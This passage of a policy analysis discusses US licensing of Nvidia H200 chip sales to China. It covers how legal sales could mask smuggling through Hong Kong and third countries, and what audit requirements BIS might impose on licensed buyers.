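China's import policy makes the trade-off worse for the United States. Chinese officials reserve H200s for training and favour Chinese chips for inference, so the legally imported chips go to the work that US controls most restrict. The US government could respond by licensing only chips like the H20, which are much better at inference than at training. But Chinese officials have discouraged companies from buying the H20, and inference is also useful to the Chinese military.

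### Can legal sales hide illegal ones?

If H200s can be sold to China under license, a smuggler can claim that one found there was sold legally, so an investigator has to trace its serial number to rule that out.

Purchase records do not always show whether a chip was smuggled into China or sold under license. On 21 October 2026, Northwestern Polytechnical University, which is on the Entity List, named a Chinese company as the supplier of two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each, according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026). That is about $62,000, more than twice the price Nvidia had planned to charge. The procurement notice did not confirm delivery or identify where the cards came from, so they could have been smuggled from a third country or resold by a licensed buyer.

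Hong Kong adds to the risk because smugglers already send chips from Europe through it. AsiaOne reports that intermediaries have moved small numbers of H200s to the mainland by indirect routes. If the stockpile holds 600,000 chips, losing 1 percent would mean losing 6,000, enough for 750 servers.

It is therefore not enough for Nvidia to know its first customer. BIS could require licensed buyers to accept surprise audits or regular location checks, and refuse further licences to any that could not account for their chips. Chinese regulators would probably object, since they previously suspected the H20 of having tracking features. Buyers need the regulators' permission to import the chips, so requiring these checks could prevent legal sales.
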